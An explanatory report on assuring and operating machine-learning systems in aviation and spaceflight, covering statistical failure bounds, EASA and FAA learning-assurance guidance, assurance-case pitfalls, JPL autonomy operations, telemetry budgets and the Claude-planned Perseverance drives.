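If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

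(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. After 10,000 clean runs, the team can say with 95 percent confidence that the craft fails in at most 3 of every 10,000 approaches. About 3,000 clean runs would be enough for the main claim. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n. If the team retrains the network to correct the fault, it has to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different network.

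Aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure, which would take one aircraft 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would take a century. Butler and Finelli at NASA concluded in 1993 that nobody can establish such rates for software by testing, and Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion that year. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if a system has run for some time without failure, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running as long again without failure.

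A thousand computers, each running a simulation 100 times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in less than three and a half years. But the result would apply only to the simulated vehicle. For example, more simulated hours would not have revealed how slowly InnoCube's wheels sometimes responded in orbit.

An assurance case can support a low failure rate with fewer tests by combining claims. Suppose the camera's error stays within 5 m in 300 independent test approaches, which shows with 95 percent confidence that larger errors occur in at most 1 percent of approaches. In another 100 approaches the camera is wrong by more than 5 m, and the laser check stops all of them, which shows with the same confidence that it misses at most 3 percent. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most 3 undetected large errors in 10,000 approaches, from 400 tests instead of the 10,000 needed to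 test that rate directly. Confidence in the combined figure is at least 90 percent, because either bound could be wrong.

The multiplication is valid only if the team tests the laser in the conditions that cause the camera's errors. Adding 50 m to the camera's reading in good light would not show whether a low sun also blinds the laser. If it does, the true figure could be close to 1 percent, ten times the rate the main claim allows.

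Operators would add little protection here, since the invented trial could not rule out an overreliance rate of 78 percent. If they stopped only the other 22 percent of wrong decisions, the rate would fall from 3 in 10,000 to about 2.3 in 10,000. The board should therefore be wary of any case that relies mainly on the operator for protection.

### Why training breaks the trace from requirement to code

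Authorities assign each piece of conventional software an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. Authorities ask developers to meet these objectives instead of demonstrating that the software fails no more than once in a billion hours.

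Many of these objectives concern tracing each software requirement to more detailed requirements, then to lines of code and to tests. For example, an engineer could trace the docking filter's speed rule to the line that calculates 0.2 + 0.002 × d. The engineer could also trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. If tests of every requirement leave a line unused, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

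The weights in a trained network can't be traced to individual requirements. Nobody chose a particular weight to meet a particular requirement, so an engineer can't say what it is for. Code coverage also becomes useless as a measure of testing. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can exercise an entire network. The code that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds, and it does this for every image, whether the answer is right or wrong.

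### Learning assurance step by step

EASA's substitute is learning assurance. Its purpose is to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the result meets its requirements and works on new and slightly altered inputs. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with design on the way down and testing on the way up. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The docking craft's image software can serve as an example, because it learned from images labelled with the true distance:

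1. **Set the requirements.** The team might require an error of at most 5 m in 99.9 percent of images, at distances of 20 to 500 m, with the sun at least 30 degrees from the camera's axis.
2. **Manage the data.** It collects images that cover these conditions, checks their labels, and keeps separate sets for training, for choosing between models and for the final test.
3. **Plan the training.** It chooses the type of network, the measures of performance and the training software, and records them so that others can trace how it produced each version.
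4. **Train the network** and compare versions on the second set of images.
5. **Verify the trained network.** It measures performance on the test images, estimates how far this will carry over to new images, and checks the effect of noise and unusual inputs.
6. **Convert the network for the flight processor.** It documents every change, such as lower numerical precision, and shows that the changes do not make the network worse.
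7. **Verify the converted network.** It repeats the tests on the flight hardware and then in the complete craft.
8. **Check the whole chain.** Someone independent of the developers confirms that the data were adequate and that the results meet the original requirements.

The second step would probably have exposed the glare problem. Once the team lists sun angle as a condition, it can count the images at each angle and see that it has none with the sun in front of the camera. The team can then collect those images, or exclude those angles from the ODD and have the monitor enforce the limit.

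In the fifth step, EASA expects a numerical bound on how much worse the network could perform on new images. Developers can get this bound directly from testing, using the 3 ÷ n rule, or calculate it from the network's complexity, though calculated bounds are often too loose to be useful for large networks. Both methods assume that images in flight resemble the test images.

Learning assurance restores part of the trace. An investigator can follow a requirement to the data, and the data to a particular version of the network, but still cannot explain why a weight has its value. EASA's early policy reflects this limit. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the agency as initially accepting no machine learning at assurance levels A or B. They add that it accepts only supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and only if the learning is completed before the system enters service.

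According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the planned industry standard for this process focuses too much on development and too little on the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, including expected error, sensitivity to input changes and behaviour outside the ODD, and to show that the deployed system meets them.

The FAA has a good point, because the same process can produce networks of different quality, as Jain and Linares found with their docking policies. But testing the finished network also has limits. Only a check of the data can show that the test images omitted glare, for example, so an assurance case needs evidence about both the development process and the finished network.

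### What binds developers in December 2026

No aviation authority has yet adopted general binding rules written for machine learning. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Ryan reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list more than a dozen regulations that EASA intends to amend, from airworthiness to controller licensing.

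EASA's concept papers are guidance. Issue 02 describes itself as neither definitive nor detailed, and Issue 03 is still a proposal, although EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. However, EASA can refer to Issue 02 in a Certification Review Item, a document that records what the agency expects of one project. The applicant then has to satisfy those expectations or agree on an alternative.

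The industry standard, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European counterpart EUROCAE, is also unfinished. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover nothing above assurance level C and will leave out human factors and information security, so a docking team that followed it would need another basis for its operator trials. Even after publication, authorities would still have to accept the standard as a way of meeting their rules.

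In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out a strategy but no detailed rules. The agency prefers to learn from individual projects, starting with low-risk ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe that company's small neural network, which suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, and the pilot always decides. Collins submitted the network's design and ODD, its training data and process, and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could show compliance. The agreement helps developers of other simple advisory tools, but is of little use to developers who want a network to fly the aircraft.

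Neither agency certifies spacecraft controllers. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, whose members include the European Space Agency, published a machine learning handbook in November 2024. The handbook is advisory, unlike the organization's standards, which become binding when a customer writes them into a contract. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026), which is also voluntary, recommends monitoring during operation and a predictable fallback, much like the filter and backup in the docking case.

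Reinforcement learning is the largest gap for the docking team, because it trained its controller that way:

| Document | Treatment of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Mentioned, without detailed guidance |
| EASA Proposed Issue 03 | Guidance included, in draft |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Left for later; covers supervised and unsupervised learning |
| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Excluded; planned for the second issue |
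| EUROCAE's gap analysis on reinforcement learning | Draft, with a target date of 30 June 2027 |
| FAA roadmap | No detailed rules for any training method |

A developer might try to avoid the gap by training a second network to copy the first one's commands, which would technically be supervised learning. But the labels would come from an unverified controller, so an authority would have good reason to object. It is simpler to rely on the filter and the backup for safety and claim no safety credit for the controller.

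### How the 2026 changes to the EU AI Act affect aviation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Most of those requirements do not apply directly to aviation products.

The Act lists aviation law in Section B of its first annex, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to the laws in that section. One of those articles, Article 108, requires the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules. These requirements cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among other things. The Commission's duty has applied since 27 July 2026. The amendment also extends it to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation regulation, including some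 on aerodromes.

Manufacturers will therefore have to comply with these requirements once they appear in aviation rules. The amendment sets no date for this, although it requires the equivalent rules for machinery to apply by 2 August 2028. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places EASA's rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027, but this is a plan, not a legal deadline. The amendment also lets EU countries permit tests of high-risk aviation AI in real conditions if they first adopt a framework for such tests and notify the Commission.

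### Whether the case only defends a decision already taken

An assurance case can become a way to justify a launch that managers have already promised. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Contractors and officials had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in the years before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that it had missed the key dangers. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. The main contractor had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and did not make this clear when it handed over the work.

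Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the format itself encourages this, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook the rest. She recommends asking them to show how the system could be unsafe. The timing of SMART's expansion raises a similar concern, because if the planned 90-day evaluation began at launch, its results could only have come after the FAA's decision.

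One remedy safety researchers have proposed is eliminative argumentation, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, in which engineers list reasons to doubt each claim and gain confidence only by ruling them out. The last column of the docking table starts such a list, and the team should show the board every unresolved doubt. The team should also set its pass marks before testing, because otherwise someone will probably find a reason to exclude a failed test. For example, it could agree not to fly if the camera's error exceeds 5 m in any of the 300 test approaches.

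Some researchers calculate a single confidence figure for the whole argument. Graydon and Holloway at NASA reviewed these methods in 2017 and found that they can give implausible results, so a board should not use such a figure to settle its decision.

These practices work better against honest bias than against pressure to launch. A team under pressure can list minor doubts and leave out the serious ones. An independent reviewer protects better, but only with access to the failed tests and the authority to refuse approval. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod, supported the safety case without having properly checked it.

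The board can also check what the team changed because of the evidence. If the team narrowed the ODD because of the glare tests, or added the laser because of the operator trial, the case probably influenced the design. If months of analysis changed nothing, the board should ask the team which result would have stopped the flight.

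## Operating an autonomous spacecraft, and what mission operators still lack

Once a review board has approved the docking craft, its operators repeat the same cycle of work throughout the mission. On a conventional mission, they write a timed sequence of commands, send it, and check that the spacecraft carried it out. With an autonomous spacecraft, they send goals, and onboard software chooses the actions and their timing. Operators therefore have to predict a range of possible actions and later work out which ones the spacecraft took.

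NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) studied this cycle in a project scheduled for 2020 to 2023. The researchers invented a mission to Neptune and its moon Triton, where a radio signal from Earth takes about four hours to arrive. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero et al., 2022) describes eight situations the spacecraft would have to handle by itself. In one, it detects a plume (an eruption of gas and dust) while mapping Triton and has to fit in extra photographs. In another, its camera resets halfway through the map. The spacecraft cannot stop and wait for instructions as it flies past Triton, which a rover in trouble can usually do.

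### Stating goals and predicting outcomes

*Operations for Autonomy* (Rossi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes a mission whose goals might be to collect more than 15 hours of magnetic field measurements and, if the spacecraft detects plumes, to make five observations at set sun angles. Each goal also has a priority and a measure of progress. For example, if a goal requires ten plume observations, each one adds 10 percent to its progress.

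A mission's goals and priorities are hard to write down. Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft*, note that missions rarely record how their goals relate to each other, because teams settle this in discussion. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), a study of Mars rover operations, likewise found that scientists and engineers work out what they want over many rounds. Planning software can only use priorities that someone has entered, so it should let teams start with rough goals and revise them.

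The team then predicts what the spacecraft might do with these goals. Vaquero and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation, which means running a simulation many times with randomly chosen conditions:

1. List what could vary, such as how long each activity takes, whether the camera fails and where plumes are active, and give each a probability.
2. Draw one value for each and run the planner in a simulated spacecraft.
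3. Repeat this many times and group the runs by the goals they achieved.
4. Examine the groups that fail or come close to a limit, change the goals, and start again.

Rare outcomes require many runs. An outcome with a 2 percent chance has a 13 percent chance of not appearing in any of 100 runs. With 10,000 runs, the team can estimate its chance to within about 0.3 percentage points. But this margin covers only random sampling error. If the team assumes that plumes last twice as long as they do, more runs will not correct the prediction.

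The team finally approves a set of goals together with the range of behaviour they could lead to. It should decide beforehand which outcomes would make it withhold approval. If the docking craft breaks its speed limit in 5 of 10,000 simulated approaches, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 10.5 in 10,000. That is slightly above the limit of 10 in the assurance case, so the team should find the cause before it sends the goals.

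### Six people and a camera reset

Castano, Vaquero and colleagues tested mock-ups of their planning and analysis tools in a three-day exercise with six participants, four from JPL flight projects and two from the research team. On the first day, the participants learned of a new plume on Triton and planned to photograph it if it was still active. They studied simulated outcomes and sent their goals on the second day, and analysed the returned data on the third. The researchers had added an unexpected camera reset during the flyby, and the spacecraft photographed the plume but only the less important of its two older targets.

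The predictions changed how the scientists negotiated. They normally argue about which observations to leave out, but here they ranked everything and let the planner drop whatever didn't fit. Detailed simulations of 10,000 scenarios gave a 2 percent chance of completing all the observations, but participants saw this only late in the exercise. One scientist complained that a team could spend a month arguing over which observation to give up before discovering that all of them might be possible. Another felt that the plan had compromised an observation when its chance of completion fell from almost 100 percent to 70 percent. Some thought it arbitrary to base such decisions on models of a place that scientists know so little about.

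After the flyby, the participants compared the returned data with groups of predicted outcomes. A spacecraft engineer suggested that if some data were missing, the best-matching group could indicate what the planner had chosen.

These findings are useful for design but are weak evidence that operators would understand a real spacecraft. The plan was simple, and the tools could not run by themselves, so a researcher clicked through the screens at the participants' request. The researchers also did not measure how often participants explained the spacecraft's behaviour correctly. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) reports a multi-day simulation that covered several flybys and concludes that operators could "confidently interpret the autonomy's decisions". Operators can be confident and wrong, so a future test should score their interpretations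 against what the software did.

### Working out what the spacecraft did

When data arrive from the spacecraft, operators have to establish what the software decided, why, and what condition the spacecraft is in. On a conventional mission, they compare the data with a single prediction, and a mismatch suggests a fault. An autonomous spacecraft can act in many ways that all serve its goals, so a mismatch may mean only that it encountered conditions other than those predicted.

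Operators can deal with this by keeping only the simulated runs that include the same events as the real mission. Suppose 30 percent of 10,000 runs include a plume and 2 percent include a camera reset. If the two are independent, about 60 runs include both, and operators can compare the real battery charge and temperatures with those runs. If no run matches, they have to simulate again using the actual events.

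A planner can hide a fault by working around it. For example, if a battery that should hold 80 watt-hours holds only 70, the planner may drop the least important photograph and complete everything else. The charge never falls below its limit, so no alarm sounds. An engineer would notice the loss only by comparing the battery's charge with its charge in other runs where the spacecraft did the same work.

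Rossi and colleagues found that people in different roles mean different things when they ask "why". A scientist may want to know why an observation is missing, while a power engineer may want to know why the heaters ran at night. Their prototype shows each task's priority, the order in which the planner placed the tasks, and the times each constraint allowed. They also recommend that every mission have an autonomy engineer who knows both the onboard software and the goals the team sent. Once this engineer has reconstructed the sequence of actions, much of the remaining analysis can proceed as on a conventional mission.

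### A telemetry budget

Reconstruction depends on the data the spacecraft sends back, known as telemetry. Suppose the docking craft records 24 values each second, such as distance, closing speed and thruster commands, and each takes four bytes:

24 × 4 × 86,400 = 8,294,400 bytes, or 8.3 MB a day

Its radio sends 10 kbit/s during one hour of contact a day:

10,000 ÷ 8 × 3,600 = 4,500,000 bytes, or 4.5 MB

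The team can therefore receive only 54 percent of the log, even if the spacecraft sends no images. Recording every two seconds would make the log fit, but it would use 92 percent of the link and could miss a one-second jump in the distance reading.

A better rule is to send what engineers cannot calculate on the ground. For example, if the controller has 40 internal units, logging them every second would add 13.8 MB a day. Engineers can recalculate those values from the inputs if they have the exact network that was running, but they need the original camera image to replay the image software. A 640 by 480 greyscale image takes 307,200 bytes at one byte per pixel. Compression would save space, but it changes the pixels and could change the distance the software calculates.

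The team might divide the day's 4,500 kB like this:

| Data | Size |
|---|---|
| All 24 values once a minute, all day | 138 kB |
| All 24 values every second, for ten minutes around each of ten events | 576 kB |
| The same for five ten-minute periods chosen at random | 288 kB |
| 1,000 event messages of 100 bytes | 100 kB |
| Eight uncompressed images, from just before and after the main events | 2,458 kB |
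| Total | 3,560 kB |

The remaining 940 kB can cover lost packets and requests from operators. The random periods are included because the software can save data around an event only if it recognises one, and it would not have recognised the sun-glare approach. Five such periods would overlap a one-hour fault on only about 22 percent of days, so the craft should also keep the full log on board. One gigabyte would hold 120 days of the log, and operators could request any ten-minute section, which would be 58 kB.

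When data are missing, engineers can estimate what probably happened. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that reports no plumes on Triton. There may be none, or the detector may have a fault. Suppose engineers expect an active plume at 30 percent of the places the craft examines, and a working detector finds 90 percent of them. It then reports nothing 73 percent of the time. If they initially see a 5 percent chance that the detector can't find anything, the chance after n reports of no plume is

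0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.73ⁿ)

This gives 7 percent after one report and 55 percent after ten. But the formula doesn't account for the possibility that plumes are rarer than expected, which would produce the same reports. One or two stored images could show which explanation is right, so the estimate is most useful for deciding what to request next.

The researchers use a more general method called a factor graph. It links each unknown quantity to the measurements and to its own value a moment earlier, and software searches for the values that best fit all the links. The software can also test whether ignoring a suspicious measurement improves the fit. An improvement would suggest a faulty sensor.

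### What the cycle looks like on Mars

Perseverance has run part of this cycle since its onboard scheduler entered service in October 2023. The scheduler revises its plan when, for example, an activity fails or finishes early or late, according to slides from JPL (2025). *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the scheduler had carried out more than 12,000 activities in over 400 plans covering more than 700 Martian days. Each plan therefore covered nearly two Martian days on average.

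Parjan and Gaines explain that operators previously used conservative models to decide when activities had to run. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the rover now spends significantly less time idle. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) puts the gain in science productivity at more than 10 percent. Both results measure the rover's output, not how well operators understood its decisions.

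Perseverance's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025 tested AI at an earlier point in the cycle, when people on Earth write the plan. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's language model, analysed orbital images and a slope map. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints, which human planners normally place. Before sending the drive commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. The rover drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second.

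Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers gave the model data and experience from years of driving rovers. The model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

NASA's article mentions no changes to the route, but Anthropic reports that engineers made minor ones. In one place, photographs from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers split the route there more precisely. This account is hard to reconcile with NASA's statement that the model used the same imagery and data as human planners. It also shows a limit of self-criticism, since the model could not correct a mistake about ripples that its images did not show clearly. Reviewers of such plans should have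 at least one source of information that the model lacked.

The drives show that a language model can produce a usable route, but two successes are too few to show how often it would produce a bad one. They rule out only failure rates above 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The rover's own navigation software also steers around obstacles between waypoints, so it might have made up for a poor one. Anthropic reports the engineers' forecast that the method will halve planning time. If Claude's routes are usually good, reviewers may start to check them less carefully. JPL could measure this by inserting a few bad waypoints into practice plans and counting how many the reviewers catch.

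### Nobody present when the spacecraft decides

The Neptune mission's operators would wait more than eight hours for a reply, and Perseverance's wait up to about 45 minutes. These delays prevent them from approving or overriding individual decisions, however good the explanations are. They can only set limits beforehand and give the spacecraft a monitor and a backup. One such limit might make an observation conditional on a plume.

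This approach became more formal in 2026, as EASA's proposed guidance covers oversight by a technical system, but only for aviation. A spacecraft team must also show that the backup can last until someone can help. Suppose the docking craft begins to hold position with 40 minutes of fuel just as it passes behind the Earth for 40 minutes. The fuel runs out as contact returns, but the team needs another eight minutes to decide what to do. The backup should therefore move the craft to a parking orbit that needs no fuel. To close the gap, a team would have to prove or test that every permitted state leaves enough fuel and power for the longest silence plus the time people need to respond.

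### Crews far from Earth

A crew on the way to Mars would be present when the software makes a decision, but the experts who now support astronauts would be on Earth. Four people might have to act as the software's operators, maintenance engineers and investigators. They would need a one-line warning during an emergency and a full record afterwards, which they could send to Earth for a second opinion when there was time.

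Mission designers can ask astronauts how much autonomy they would accept, but few people have flown in space. Surveys can reach more people by including analogue astronauts, who live for weeks or months in simulated space habitats on Earth. Analogue astronauts have experienced isolation and delayed messages, but their lives have not depended on the equipment in the same way, so a survey should report the two groups separately. The samples will still be small. If 15 of 20 respondents said they would let software control life support, the true share among similar people could be anywhere from 51 to 91 percent. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be unusually interested in AI.

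Stated preferences are also a poor guide to behaviour. In Buçinca's experiments, people performed best with the designs they liked least. A stronger study would give crews in a simulated habitat a system that occasionally fails, delay their messages to Earth, and record when they follow the system.

### Explanations that few operators have tested

The tools in this field have had little testing with the people who would use them. JPL's exercise had six participants, and the evidence on Crosscheck and Playbook came from informal feedback and mostly from novices. The 2026 Project Bluebird sessions involved professional air traffic controllers, but their work differs from spacecraft operations because they watch aircraft live and can speak to the pilots.

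Part of the problem is that developers often build ground tools late. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* describes rover tools that teams created months after operations began, when they realised they needed to coordinate better. Rossi and colleagues recommend developing flight software and ground tools together, because analysts may discover that they need a value the spacecraft does not send. Rossi's team planned to use its tools in later projects, including CADRE, a group of small Moon rovers. A real mission would provide much stronger evidence than mock-ups.

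A team can test both the explanations and the telemetry budget before launch by simulating, for example, 30 decisions, some with hidden faults. Operators would reconstruct each decision using only the data the radio could return, and colleagues with the full record would score the reconstructions. If operators explained a glare failure correctly in only 12 of 30 cases, the team could add a measurement or change the display and repeat the test with new cases. This would directly show whether the data were sufficient, which a questionnaire about the display would not.

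### Too few failures to learn from

Successful missions give operators little experience of failure. InnoCube's monitor never had to intervene, and both drives planned with Claude went well, so operators can't learn from these missions when to distrust the software.

Rehearsals can supply the missing failures. Suppose each of the docking mission's 12 operators faces one seeded failure a month. After eight months the team has 96 responses, enough to estimate how often these 12 people miss a failure to within about 10 percentage points. It would learn much less about the operators who later replace them. If 37 percent of the variation comes from differences between people, as in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, 12 people can never provide more information about operators in general than

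12 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 32 independent responses

even if the rehearsals continue for years. That leaves a margin of about 17 points. Missions would have to pool their results to do better, using the same kinds of failure and the same scoring. The rate in real operations may also be worse, because people expect trouble in a rehearsal.

### Software that changes in flight

Updating an autonomous system can make a spacecraft safer, but it can also change where the spacecraft makes mistakes, so what operators have learned about its weaknesses may no longer apply. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that a software update improved Perseverance's autonomous navigation while it worked on the rim of Jezero Crater between September 2024 and December 2025. InnoCube's team retrained its controller between test flights.

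The models on the ground have to change too. If engineers update the planner's battery model but not the one that predicts outcomes, the two models' predictions will differ and operators may look for a fault that does not exist. Vaquero and colleagues concluded that automatic conversion between different kinds of model is often impractical, so they made one engineer responsible for approving every change and making sure that the related models change with it.

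That helps with consistency but doesn't show operators what will change. Before sending the spacecraft a new controller, the docking team could run the old and new versions on 10,000 recorded states. If the two versions choose different actions in 150 of those states, engineers can group the 150 by distance, speed and lighting and show operators the largest groups. The craft could also run the new version during several approaches without letting it control the thrusters, and send back the cases where its actions differed from the old version's. The team should keep the old version on board in case the new one performs badly.

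Language models add another difficulty because their suppliers replace them often. Neither NASA's article nor Anthropic's names the version of Claude that planned the drives. Operators who rely on such a model should record the exact version and repeat their tests before switching to another.

### Anomaly records that stay private

Airlines learn from each other's problems. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976, and it publishes reports from pilots and controllers without their names. An international convention also requires countries to investigate serious accidents. No comparable international rule requires the owner of an uncrewed spacecraft to publish what went wrong in orbit. A commercial operator has reasons not to publish, since a report might worry customers and insurers or reveal a design.

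Some teams publish the faults they find. InnoCube's researchers described wheels that responded up to 20 seconds late, and in 2026 Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues reported the pointing error they had found in ground tests. Other teams can add such faults to their simulations with very little effort. But each paper covers one spacecraft, and researchers choose which faults to include, so nobody can use these papers to calculate how common a fault is.

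A shared record would need the software version, the inputs and action, what the operators knew at the time, and the outcome. It would also need the number of hours or decisions without a fault, because ten failures in 100 approaches is a much higher failure rate than ten in 100,000. Companies would probably contribute only if an independent body removed their names. Government agencies could start by requiring reports from the missions they pay for.

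### Standards without a regulator

An aviation authority can refuse to approve an aircraft, but a spacecraft's review board usually belongs to the organisation that wants to fly the mission. Neither the European machine learning handbook for space nor the 2026 guidelines by Neophytides is binding, so a team under pressure can skip any recommendations it finds inconvenient.

Copying aviation's draft rules would not fill this gap, because aircraft operators do not face four-hour signal delays, daily data limits or a vehicle that nobody can recover. A space standard could instead require mission teams to report three things that a reviewer can check: how long the backup keeps the spacecraft safe without contact, what share of simulated decisions operators can reconstruct from the planned telemetry, and which tests the team repeats after an update. Space agencies can write these requirements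 into their contracts without waiting for new laws.
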